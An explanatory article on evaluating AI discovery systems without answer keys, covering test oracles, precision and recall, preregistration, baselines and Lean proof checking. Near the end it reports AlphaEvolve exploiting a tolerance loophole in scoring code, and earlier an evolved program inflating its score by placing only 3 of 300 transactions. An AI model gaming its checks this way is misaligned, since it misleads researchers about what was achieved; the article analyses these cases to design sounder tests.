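# Testing AI systems that search for unknown discoveries

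## Why discoveries cannot be checked against known answers

A discovery system is an AI system, together with its tools and procedures, built to find answers that nobody yet has. The answers may be proofs of open mathematical problems, molecules that work as drugs, materials with a wanted property, or explanations for observations that scientists cannot account for. Existing systems work in very different ways. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes FunSearch, which has produced new mathematical results by having a language model write programs and an automatic evaluator score them. It also covers A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that synthesised dozens of inorganic compounds, and Robin, which combines hypotheses drawn from the biological literature with laboratory experiments. A candidate is an output that a discovery system proposes as a discovery and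 that nobody has yet confirmed.

Most AI testing relies on an answer key. To measure how well a program reads X-rays, for example, a tester runs it on images that radiologists have already labelled and counts how often it agrees with the labels. A discovery system has no answer key, because nobody would need to run the search if the answers were already known. Software testers faced this problem decades before language models existed and developed most of the vocabulary for it.

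### Oracles and the oracle assumption

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026) divides a software test into four parts: an input, the program under test, the output, and an oracle, which is any way of deciding whether the output is correct. The review's example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given the input 1900, the function returns "false". To check that answer, the tester needs a source outside the function for the rule that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The first three parts are usually easy to arrange, and most of the difficulty is in finding an oracle.

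In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker (1982) named the belief that a tester can routinely tell whether an output is correct the "oracle assumption". She argued that this belief is often false. She called a program non-testable if it has no oracle (a way to tell whether its output is correct), or if one exists in theory but working out the correct output is too difficult in practice. According to *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* (Patel and Hierons, 2018), researchers now use "non-testable system" interchangeably with "oracle problem", which is the difficulty of testing a system when no practical oracle exists.

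Weyuker sorted non-testable programs into three classes. Some programs produce too much output for anyone to check all of it in practice. In other cases, the tester has a misconception and checks the output against the wrong specification. For example, a tester who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will report a fault when a leap-year function correctly returns "false" for 1900. People write the third class of programs to find the answer in the first place, and Weyuker wrote that there would be "no need to write such programs, if the correct answer were known".

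Discovery systems can suffer from all three conditions at once. A search may return thousands of candidates, and an expert may reject a correct but surprising result because it conflicts with a textbook that is wrong. But discovery systems most closely fit the class of programs written to determine the answer, and Patel and Hierons note that the oracle problem can arise in a system designed to discover new knowledge. In a conventional scientific calculation, such as computing the stresses in a bridge, the correct output follows from the equations, and a second team could in principle work it out by hand. By contrast, whether a new molecule cures an infection does not follow from any equations available to the tester, so more computing alone will not settle it.

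### Rejecting wrong answers without the right one

Weyuker pointed out that a tester who lacks a full oracle can often still say with confidence that a result is wrong, without knowing the right one. She called the means of doing so a partial oracle. Her example is a program that computes sines. Suppose the program receives an angle of 42° and the tester knows only that sin 30° = 0.5 and sin 45° = 0.7071. Because the sine increases between 30° and 45°, the tester can reject any result that is not between 0.5 and 0.7071.

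Between 30° and 45° the sine rises steadily, so sin 42° must be below 0.7071. The curve also bends downward over this range, so it lies above the straight line joining the two remembered points. At 42°, which is 12 of the 15 degrees along, the height of that line is

0.5 + (12/15) × (0.7071 − 0.5) = 0.6657.

The correct answer therefore lies between 0.6657 and 0.7071. A program that mistakes degrees for radians returns −0.9165 for this input, and the tester can reject it at once. A program that computes the cosine by mistake returns 0.7431 and fails as well. But a program with an off-by-one error that computes sin 43° returns 0.6820, which is wrong and falls comfortably inside the interval. (The true value is 0.6691.)

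More background knowledge tightens the check. A curve that bends downward lies below each of its tangents, so the value at 42° must be less than 0.6701, the height of the 45° tangent at that point. This narrows the interval from a width of 0.0414 to 0.0044, which lets the tester reject 0.6820. A wrong answer of 0.6680 would still pass, because these facts rule out some wrong answers without identifying the right one.

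### Sound and complete oracles

The standard survey of the field, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, gives exact terms for the two ways in which an oracle can fail. Write D(a) for "the oracle accepts the output a". Write G(a) for "a is in fact correct". G stands for the ground truth, the actual state of affairs that a perfect oracle would report. Barr and colleagues treat G as a conceptual device, since nobody can know it in any but the most trivial cases. They then define two properties:

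- An oracle is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a): every output that it accepts is correct.
- An oracle is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a): it accepts every output that is correct.

A tester can rely on a sound oracle when it accepts an output, though it may also reject correct outputs. A complete oracle accepts every correct output, so its rejections are reliable, but it may also accept incorrect ones. The sine check is complete but unsound. It never rejects the correct value, 0.6691, but it also accepts 0.6680. Most of the checks for discoveries that take little effort aim to be complete but not sound, so a false candidate can pass many of them. Barr and colleagues note that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

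An unsound oracle can greatly overstate a system's success. *Auditing Discovery Claims* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on 43 targets in RNA design, where the aim is to find RNA sequences that fold into given shapes. The system succeeded on all 43 according to a single automatic oracle, but on only one according to a panel of three predictors. A report that gave only the oracle's figure would have shown a perfect score. The panel's figure doesn't establish that exactly one design works, because the panel also consists of predictors, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what their audit can establish.

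Barr and colleagues also sort oracles into four families by the source of their information. A specified oracle uses a formal statement of what the program should do. Even a partial specification is useful. For example, a rule that no carbon atom in a proposed drug may have five ordinary bonds will reject some nonsense molecules, although it can't show whether the rest cure anything. A derived oracle uses other evidence, such as documentation, an earlier version of the program, a second program written independently by another team (a pseudo-oracle), or a relation that must hold between outputs for related inputs (a metamorphic relation). An implicit oracle needs no knowledge of the subject, only general facts such as that a crash is nearly always a fault. The fourth is a human, who has to judge the output when none of the others is available.

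Few publications on test oracles address the problem most relevant to discovery systems, which is how to manage when no automatic oracle is available. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with specified oracles, 245 with derived oracles and 76 with implicit ones, which leaves 56 on managing without an automatic oracle. Relying on people instead is also risky. The survey reports an experiment by Staats and colleagues on Daikon, a tool that watches a program run and infers rules that the program seems to obey. Participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules that Daikon had inferred from a set of Java programs. They could inspect the code, whereas an expert who judges a candidate discovery often has less information.

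### Why the ground truth is missing

Evaluators can test an AI system that reads X-rays against existing labels that give the ground truth or a good approximation to it. They have no such label for a molecule that no chemist has ever made. The molecule either would or would not stop a bacterium from growing, but nobody has tested it. Evaluators can use existing knowledge to reject a candidate that conflicts with it, but they cannot use it to confirm the part of the candidate that goes beyond what people already know, which is the part that makes it a discovery. Confirming that part of a claim about nature requires a new observation.

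A tester can hold out some existing measurements, let the system propose a rule from the rest and check the rule against those held out, but this only tests the rule under the conditions the measurements cover. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) accepts that this is enough for many applications, but argues that it is not enough for scientific rules, which scientists want to apply to conditions the data do not cover. A rule may predict well in one regime and fail in another, and held-out measurements from the first regime will not expose the failure. A search for something new tends to end up in such unfamiliar conditions.

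The cost and delay of experiments are a separate obstacle. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes physical verification in the natural sciences as slow, partial and itself in need of interpretation. Testing every idea is impractical when a system generates them in seconds, so its designers give it a cheaper score to follow. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, insist on keeping that score separate from the judgment of whether a hypothesis is true. Their example is the AI co-scientist, in which a language model judges a tournament between hypotheses and the results give each one an Elo rating, as in chess. The ratings determine which hypotheses get further work. A high rating does not make a hypothesis true, and selected hypotheses in biomedicine are still tested in the laboratory.

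He and colleagues also cite a measurement of the gap between validation scores and hidden test results on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions with a full answer key. Agents search using their own validation scores and submit the solution that scores best. Their rate of winning medals would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher if they had submitted whichever of their solutions did best on the hidden test. Some of that difference is probably luck, since choosing a winner after seeing the results always makes the choice look better than it is. Even so, agents relying on validation scores often chose the wrong solution in a domain where scoring is easy and precise.

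External validation seems to be rare. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems, most built for computational work, and found nine that ran a closed research loop on their own. Seven only re-ran their procedures mechanically, and the developers of another claimed validation without an external check. The one system with external validation inside its loop predates language-model agents. The sample is small, and Ding and colleagues ask readers to treat their interpretive figures as rough.

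### What confirmation takes in different fields

Mathematical discoveries are comparatively easy to check. A theorem's truth depends on axioms and rules of inference that a computer can store in full, so a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a formal proof) can verify a proof without any experiment. Counterexamples to conjectures are easier still, because anyone can check whether the proposed object has the stated properties. Ding and colleagues observe that the verification gap nearly vanishes with an exact, low-effort check of this kind. The remaining questions are mostly whether the result is new and interesting, and whether the formal statement captures the question people had in mind.

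A laboratory assay measures some effect of a physical sample, so someone must buy or make the compound and run it beside controls whose behaviour is known. The reading is also noisy. Barr and colleagues allow for this with a probabilistic oracle, which only has to be right appreciably more than half the time, because repetition can then raise confidence as high as the tester likes. If an assay is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of three runs is right about 90% of the time. Repetition does not correct an error that all the runs share, such as one caused by a contaminated batch. The assay also doesn't test the explanation for the result. Ding and colleagues point out that a language model can obtain a genuine measurement and attach an invented mechanism to it.

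Before anyone can measure a new material's useful properties, a laboratory must find out whether it can make the material and whether the product is the one the system predicted. The same elements in the same proportions can crystallise in different arrangements, called phases, and only some of them may have the wanted property. Ding and colleagues describe a platform, developed by Ament and colleagues, that heats samples with a laser, uses optical spectroscopy to detect when the phase changes, and confirms the product's identity with a separate structural measurement. The platform stabilised a form of bismuth oxide at room temperature. Even several instruments together can misidentify a phase if none of them detects the feature that distinguishes it. A-Lab's robot made a material for each new compound it reported, but other scientists questioned how it had identified the phases, and therefore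 which materials it had made.

Clinical treatments take the longest to confirm. The outcome needed to check a treatment does not exist until doctors have given it to patients, usually alongside a randomly assigned comparison group, and followed both groups long enough to see a difference. Ding and colleagues note that using AI to predict trial results is circular, because only the trial could verify the prediction, which is meant to inform whether and how to run that trial. These systems instead give reasons that a reviewer can trace. The reviewer can confirm that the cited evidence is real and that the inference is not obviously faulty, but the treatment may still fail. Success at an earlier stage does not guarantee success in patients either, since a compound that kills bacteria in a dish may be toxic or may never reach the infected tissue. Ethics and expense also limit how many candidates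 reach a trial.

### Precision, recall and the candidates nobody tests

Because confirmation is expensive, laboratories usually test the candidates that the system ranks highest. This is sensible if the aim is to find something useful, but it is an incomplete test of the system. It shows how many of the top-ranked candidates are real discoveries, but not how many real discoveries the system ranked too low to be tested.

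Precision is the share of a system's candidates that are correct. Recall is the share of all the correct answers in the search space that the system finds. In an invented example, a system searches 10,000 alloys, of which 100 resist a certain kind of corrosion, and proposes 50 candidates.

| | Resists corrosion | Does not resist | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed by the system | 30 | 20 | 50 |
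| Not proposed | 70 | 9,880 | 9,950 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is 30/50, or 60%, and recall is 30/100, or 30%. The two can differ by much more than this. A system that proposed all 10,000 alloys would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, while one that proposed a single correct alloy would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 1%.

Suppose a laboratory tests only the 50 proposed alloys. It can fill in the top row of the table and calculate precision, but it cannot calculate recall, which also depends on the row below. The laboratory would find 30 resistant alloys among the 50 whether the system had overlooked none, making recall 100%, or 970, making recall 3%. Testing the 50 more carefully cannot distinguish these cases, so someone has to test alloys that the system passed over. With the numbers in the table, it would take about 142 such tests, on average, to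 find one missed success, and few laboratories will choose to do that.

False candidates therefore come to light sooner or later if anyone follows them up, but *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* points out that a missed discovery leaves no output to check. A failed search is ambiguous even in mathematics, where proposed answers can be checked reliably. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026) considers asking a system to improve published bounds (proven limits on a quantity) in quantum information theory. One success would show that the system can do original work, but after a failure nobody could tell whether the bound was already as tight as possible or the system was not good enough.

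A tester can count what an AI system misses if the tester already knows what there is to find. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery*, Cang (2026) left a narrow peak out of the starting data and let two AI scientists, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, choose further experiments over 32 trials. A common strategy is to experiment where the models that fit the existing data disagree most. Here, simple curves fitted the data and agreed with one another across the gap that hid the peak, so the strategy gave no reason to look there. Both systems sampled the region of the peak less often than a random search did, and the one that followed the strategy more closely missed the peak in all 32 trials. A tester who did not know about the peak would have seen only curves that fitted all the available data well.

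## Writing the claim and the test plan before the search

A tester who decides what counts as success after seeing the results can nearly always find a success to report. If the best molecule from a drug search turns out to be weak but cheap to make, the write-up can praise its low cost. Clinical researchers guard against this by preregistering their trials, which means depositing their hypotheses and planned analysis with a third party before the data exist. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes the same rule for AI scientists, which would enter each hypothesis in a machine-readable repository before any simulation or laboratory test. It argues that automated loops can multiply selective reporting by orders of magnitude, and that registration would take only one extra software call.

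A plan can even predate the system it tests. On 25 March 2026, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) fixed its datasets, 11 configurations, exclusion rules, thresholds, and a rule for which future models would qualify. Because the six models that met the rule were released later, nobody could have adjusted the protocol to suit them.

### An invented antibacterial search

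In this invented example, a laboratory has 100,000 untested molecules and wants to find those that stop a certain bacterium from growing. It has already tested 2,000 others, drawn at random from the same collection, and found 10 active ones (0.5%). That suggests about 500 of the 100,000 are active, but because the count of 10 is so small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 240 to 920. An AI system will search the 100,000 and nominate 1,000 candidates, of which the laboratory can afford to test 200.

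If 500 molecules are active, even a perfect system can't exceed 50% precision over 1,000 nominations. If 100 of the nominated molecules are active, precision is 10% and recall is 20%. By comparison, 1,000 molecules drawn at random would include about five active ones.

### Four claims in one

Suppose the laboratory later announces that AI has discovered a new antibacterial. The announcement combines four claims, and any one of them can be false while the others are true.

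| Claim | What would refute it | Cheapest check that could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The result is correct | The bacterium grows normally in the molecule's presence | Repeat the assay with a fresh sample beside a control |
| It is new | An earlier paper, patent or database entry reports the same activity | Search the literature for the structure |
| It matters | The molecule falls short of a standard set in advance, such as the potency of an existing drug | Compare the measured potency with published figures |
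| The system produced it | People supplied the decisive idea, or an undirected search does as well | Read the prompts and logs, then compare with a baseline |

Mathematics has clear examples of results that are correct but not new. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks which are still open. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), one of the Erdős problems counted among recent AI successes, number 397, was a question from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. A literature search can catch such cases with little effort. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), researchers used GPT-5 to find published solutions to 10 problems that the website had not marked as solved. Priority disputes can be much harder to settle, but the plan should at least specify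 who will search, where, and before which announcement.

Importance is partly a matter of taste, which is a good reason to judge it in advance. For the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems then open, requiring that a human's solution to each would merit a paper in a high-level journal. He concedes that the choice is personal and that some of the 68 may have surprisingly simple solutions. But he chose them before the benchmark ran, so he could not call a problem important because a system had solved it.

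### The system, the help it gets and its budget

The claim that "the system" made a discovery has no definite meaning until the plan lists the system's parts, including the exact model, its tools, and the harness (the software that runs the model and passes results back to it). *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the whole combination for this reason. On three tasks in the design of gene-therapy viruses, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.741 in the paper's specialised environment and 0.716 in a general-purpose coding harness.

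The description should also include any human help the system received. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested ShinkaEvolve, a program that has language models repeatedly edit earlier solutions, on the problem of packing circles into a square. It reached a known bound in three runs out of three with expert hints in the prompt, and in one out of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but a result on a different problem is stronger evidence that human help matters. Every method tested on that problem had reached a bound of 0.3521, where lower is better and the previous record was 0.3523. After the researchers reformulated the problem, every method reached 0.3482, so the change that mattered most came from people.

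The plan should therefore specify who may intervene, when and how, and require the team to save every prompt. It can use the 0-to-5 scale of autonomy in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) as shorthand. At level 2, a system may propose experiments but needs people to select, approve or relay its work. At level 3, it chooses and runs experiments within a question that people have set. The invented search is at level 2 because people test the candidates in the laboratory.

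The budget needs a unit as well as an amount. Researchers using evolutionary search, the method behind ShinkaEvolve, often count proposals (candidate programs). In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) instead counted tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Across 600 logged runs, one evolutionary proposal used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because each prompt includes earlier programs along with the task. An independent attempt from scratch used between 4,100 and 6,000. Two methods with the same number of proposals could therefore differ about sixfold in token use.

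The search budget can also determine which method performs best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a task on which the strategy that ranked worst with one starting point ranked best with forty, so a test plan that names a single budget supports conclusions about that budget only.

### Counting every attempt

A hypothesis test at the 5% level gives a false alarm for 5% of the false hypotheses it examines. If a system tests 1,000 false hypotheses, about 50 will look like successes, and a report on the best few would be convincing. Even with only 20 independent tests of false hypotheses, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

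Even when some of the hypotheses are true, most of the reported successes can still be false. Suppose there are also 10 true hypotheses and the test detects 80% of them. The system then reports about 58 successes, of which eight are real, a precision of 14%. The tester could set a stricter threshold, such as 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005 for each test, which keeps the expected number of false alarms at about 0.05. But the test would then miss more of the true hypotheses, and the tester can't calculate the threshold without knowing that about 1,000 tests were run.

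Public claims of AI discovery often omit the number of problems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", which leaves what they call "a numerator without a denominator". For example, OpenAI announced results on ten problems in August 2026, but readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems its model attempted.

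*From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses a project in which AI screened 700 Erdős conjectures labelled open, and human experts evaluated the output. The researchers classed 13 as addressed, but for eight of these they had located an existing solution, and only five solutions seemed to be new. The ratio 13/700 is not a rate of successful proof, because it counts those eight and because nobody had established that all 700 conjectures were really open.

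The benchmark by Adamczewski and Bloom used a fixed list of attempts. Five AI systems each tried all 68 problems once, without human guidance and with limits of $300 and 72 hours per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. These scores may understate the systems' mathematical ability, because they had to write their proofs in the formal language Lean and might have found arguments they couldn't formalise.

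The tester's own attempts count as well. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes an auditing protocol in which every audit started, finished or not, uses up part of an error allowance set in advance. In practice this calls for a numbered register, kept outside the team, that records each run when it begins. A team that fills in the register at the end will tend to leave out runs that crashed or went badly.

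### Sealing the candidates

Sealing the candidates means fixing the list before anyone checks an item on it. In the invented search, the system would write out its 1,000 nominations in ranked order. The tester would then compute a cryptographic hash of the file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the contents, and deposit the hash with an outside party. The assays would begin only after that. Without the seal, someone who saw the first failures could quietly drop similar molecules from the list and raise its apparent precision.

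The rule for choosing among results must also be written before the search. If a system runs ten searches and submits one list, the plan must specify how the system picks that list, and the system must choose it before final scoring.

A written promise to withhold scores may not be enough. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (2026) describes a preregistered machine-learning experiment with a plan to withhold all scores until 60 training runs had finished. The automated pipeline instead scored each run as it finished, so the researchers had already seen outcomes when they later corrected a denominator in their records. They disclosed the breach and report making no changes to the scientific protocol based on the results, but they had lost the protection the delay was meant to give. Software that blocks early access to scores would have been safer than an instruction.

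### Baselines with the same budget

A large enough search makes discoveries without any skill. A laboratory that tested 10,000 molecules at random from the invented library would find about 50 active ones and could truthfully announce 50 new antibacterials. To show skill, a system has to find more than an undirected search does with the same number of tests.

With 200 tests, a random search finds one active molecule on average, and it finds none 37% of the time. If 200 of the system's nominations yielded two active molecules, that would be double the random average, but a random search would do at least as well 26% of the time. If they yielded twenty, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. These figures depend on the earlier estimate that 0.5% of molecules are active, so it would be prudent to test some randomly chosen molecules with the same assay in the same weeks.

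A random baseline also makes a score easier to interpret. Wang and colleagues score forecasts of how far drugs will progress towards approval for new diseases, on a scale where perfect forecasts get 1. Guesses drawn at random from the historical outcomes score 0.869 on average. A score of 0.90 is therefore only (0.90 − 0.869)/(1 − 0.869), or about 24%, of the way from random guessing to perfect forecasts.

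Other baselines remove one component at a time. A tester can check whether an elaborate search procedure adds anything by having the same language model write many independent answers and keeping the best. Gideoni and colleagues did this on nine mathematical problems with $20 for each. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them, and a simple sequential version did so on six, although they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Oved and colleagues compared methods at equal token cost and found that evolution led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It led by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on a single geometry problem. They describe these margins as lower bounds, because evolution was still improving when the comparison ended. Even so, most of the success on these tasks seems to come from the model and the number of attempts.

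The same validity checks must apply to the baseline and the system. In the same comparison, one evolved program for scheduling database transactions scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of the 300 transactions. Once Oved and colleagues required every program to place all 300, the method's advantage fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

For a system that learns from its own experiments, a useful baseline is a copy that gets the same starting information but no new measurements. Ning and colleagues tested 96 such copies on each of two real datasets, and none matched the earlier result. With no successes in n independent attempts, the 99% upper limit on the chance of success per attempt is 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 4.7% for n = 96. Fresh runs with measurements matched the result in 9 of 30 attempts on one dataset and 16 of 30 on the other, so even the full system often failed to repeat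 the earlier result.

The plan also stopped Ning and colleagues from claiming too much. They compared runs that received measurements with fresh runs that received uninformative replies instead, and they had required the lower end of the confidence interval for the difference to reach 0.30. Neither dataset met that requirement, so they recorded both comparisons as inconclusive, even though the runs with uninformative replies matched the result in 0 of 30 cases on both datasets.

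### A worked specification

Wang and colleagues put much of such a plan into a five-part document called a problem manifest, which every run on the problem inherits. One of their problems is to design better versions of the protein shell of adeno-associated virus, which doctors use to carry genes into patients' cells. The right-hand column applies the same headings to the invented search.

| Part of the manifest | Virus shell design | Invented antibacterial search |
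|---|---|---|
| Question and success criterion | Shells that are new, can be manufactured and reach the intended target | Molecules that cut bacterial growth by 90% at a stated concentration in two separate assays |
| Task decomposition | Predict viability, target tissue and structure, then design sequences | Predict activity, remove likely poisons, rank the remainder |
| Target outcome and hidden verifier | Withheld laboratory measurements, standing in for benefit to patients | Assay results for 200 sealed candidates |
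| Data and tools | Specified data and software, with scores available only through a metered tool | The library, the 2,000 earlier results and one named simulator |
| Resource budgets | Limits on time, computing, tool calls and data access | 1,000 nominations, 200 assays and a fixed sum for computing |

The success criterion only requires that someone can recognise the answer, not that they already know it. None of the five headings covers baselines, human help or a search for earlier work, so a tester has to add these. Elsewhere, Wang and colleagues fix the baselines in advance for a challenge to rank compounds that might treat Parkinson's disease: a random ranking, a conventional method and a partner's preliminary list. Their logs keep rejected and malformed attempts within a run, but a tester can't tell from one run's log whether other runs went unreported.

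Apodex, the organisation behind the manifest, also built apodex-1.1, one of the systems it evaluates. The report emphasises that apodex-1.1 beat the best published methods on all four virus tasks. But in the report's comparison, apodex-1.1 comes fifth on average over the three prediction tasks, behind Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8. Seven of the other entries also beat the published average, so the published methods were evidently an easy baseline.

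A developer who knows the answers can tune the system with the test in mind, even if the answers are hidden from the system. Ning and colleagues propose that an independent authority approve the question, hold the sealed test and record the plan before the run. They ran their own audits themselves, without such an authority, so they marked every pass as lacking a formal certificate.

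## Checking candidates by proof or direct computation

Some answers are very hard to find but easy to check. In 1769 the mathematician Leonhard Euler conjectured that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. The conjecture stood until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer search to find that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, and anyone can confirm this by hand in a few minutes without knowing how the search worked. The arithmetic is a sound and complete oracle for the claim that these numbers refute Euler's conjecture, but the invented antibacterial search has no such check.

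### How Lean checks a proof

A single example can refute a general claim, but no number of examples can prove one that covers infinitely many cases. That takes a proof, and long proofs are easy to get wrong. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant in which people write both the statement and the proof in a form that a computer can check. This small theorem in Lean says that the sum of two even numbers is even:

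```
theorem even_sum (a b : ℕ)
    (ha : ∃ m, a = 2 * m) (hb : ∃ n, b = 2 * n) :
    ∃ k, a + b = 2 * k := by
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨m + n, by omega⟩
```

The statement is everything before the first ":=". It takes two natural numbers, a and b, and assumes that a is twice some number m and b is twice some number n. It concludes that a + b is twice some number k. The proof extracts m and n from the assumptions and uses m + n as k. A built-in routine called "omega" then proves the remaining equation, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).

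Lean expands these short commands into an explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that contains only the basic rules of the logic. The kernel checks that each step follows from those rules, an axiom or an earlier theorem, and that the last step is the stated theorem. If the proof used m × n as the value of k, Lean would report an error, because 2m + 2n does not always equal 2mn.

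The tester only has to trust the kernel. A language model may have written the proof by trial and error, and omega may contain bugs, but a correct kernel will reject any false step either one produces. Programmers have also written independent kernels, so a tester can check an important proof with more than one.

Lean's acceptance is therefore very strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms. Its rejection is much weaker evidence that the argument is wrong, because the argument may be right in outline but lack a detail, or may depend on mathematics that nobody has yet written in Lean. In the sine check, by contrast, only the rejections were reliable.

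Without a formal proof, the tester must rely on experts. In February 2026 OpenAI ran an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems that require complete arguments in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that the correctness of such arguments is hard to establish without expert review.

Formalising a proof used to take specialists months or years, but AI systems have made it much faster. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*, OpenAI's agents took about 88 hours to reach the result and another 17 to formalise and verify it in Lean. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize for the problem, described the problem as "apparently" solved and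 said the proof still needed analysis and verification.

### A true statement that says too little

The kernel checks the formal statement that someone gives it, which may differ from the problem that mathematicians care about. Consider the twin prime conjecture, a well-known open problem. It claims that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. One way to express "infinitely many" is to say that, however large a number n is, some pair lies above it:

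```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p > n ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

Suppose the person who writes the formal statement leaves out "p > n":

```
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime
```

This version requires only that a pair of twin primes exist for every n, and the pair no longer has to be larger than n. So p = 3 works every time, because 3 and 5 are both prime. Lean correctly accepts a one-line proof of this statement, but it would be false to claim that the twin prime conjecture now has a machine-checked proof.

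Other mismatches are harder to spot. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a formula that contains n − 5 has an unintended value for every n below 5. Division by zero also gives 0 instead of an error. A statement can look correct but be wrong because it uses a faulty definition from another file, so a reviewer has to read the definitions as well.

As a precaution, someone outside the team can write the formal statement before the search begins. A Lean tool called Comparator can then read this statement from a "challenge file" and check that the submitted proof establishes exactly that statement using only permitted axioms. This would catch a system that changed the statement, but it would not catch a mistake in the challenge file itself, such as leaving out "p > n".

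The tester should therefore test the formal statement too. Setting n = 1,000 in the correct version of the twin prime conjecture gives a pair above 1,000. The same substitution in the faulty version puts no limit on the size of the pair, which exposes the missing condition. It is also worth spending an hour trying to prove the statement by trivial means, because if a famous open problem has a one-line proof, the formal statement is almost certainly wrong.

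### Axioms, missing steps and earlier work

Lean lets users add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. A dishonest or careless user could add the hardest step as an axiom and prove everything else. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", for unfinished steps. A file containing it still compiles, with a warning that is easy to miss in a large project.

The command "#print axioms" deals with both problems by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Most mathematics in Lean depends on at most three standard axioms, and a proof that uses "sorry" adds an extra entry to the list. An additional axiom can be legitimate, as when a proof depends on a published theorem that nobody has yet formalised. Lean has then verified only that the new result follows from the published one, and the person reporting the result should say so.

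Even a flawless formal proof doesn't show whether a result is new. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), each of the ten results OpenAI announced in August 2026 came with a machine-checkable formal proof. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had initially said there had been no progress on the main results for at least a decade. The complaint concerned credit and novelty, which Lean does not check. Lean also can't show whether a model found the proof alone, since its kernel would accept the same file from anyone.

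### Constructions scored by exact programs

In many open problems, the goal is to find an object instead of a proof, such as the largest set of points that avoids some pattern. A program can check and score the object, and a discovery system can use that score to direct its search. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, was an early success with this approach.

One of FunSearch's problems was to find as large a cap set as possible in eight dimensions. Each point has eight coordinates, each of which is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 points. Three different points form a line if their coordinates add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, and a cap set is a set of points that contains no line. FunSearch found a program that builds a cap set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496.

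The number of ways to choose 512 points from 6,561 has nearly 780 digits, so nobody could try them all. Checking one choice is quick. Any two points determine the third point on their line, so the program takes each of the 512 × 511/2 = 130,816 pairs, works out the third point and checks whether it is in the set. If none of these third points is in the set, the set is valid, which proves that a cap set of 512 points exists. Ruling out one of 513 points would require a separate proof.

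AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies the same idea to larger programs and a wider range of problems. Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025). Tao reported that it was extremely good at finding loopholes in their scoring code. One problem asked for a polygon in which every vertex is equally far from four of the others. The scorer treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve exploited this by placing many vertices in almost the same spot.

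To see why this works in a simplified case, suppose the scorer ignores differences below one millionth, and eight vertices form two clusters of four, each less than a millionth across. The distances from a vertex to two points can't differ by more than the distance between those points. The scorer therefore counts each vertex as equally far from all four vertices in the other cluster, and accepts a shape that does not solve the problem.

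Exact arithmetic closes this loophole because it counts distances as equal only if they are exactly equal. For problems with inequalities, such as packing circles without overlap, a tester can use interval arithmetic, which calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for each quantity. The scorer then accepts a packing only if the circles stay apart in the worst case within those limits.

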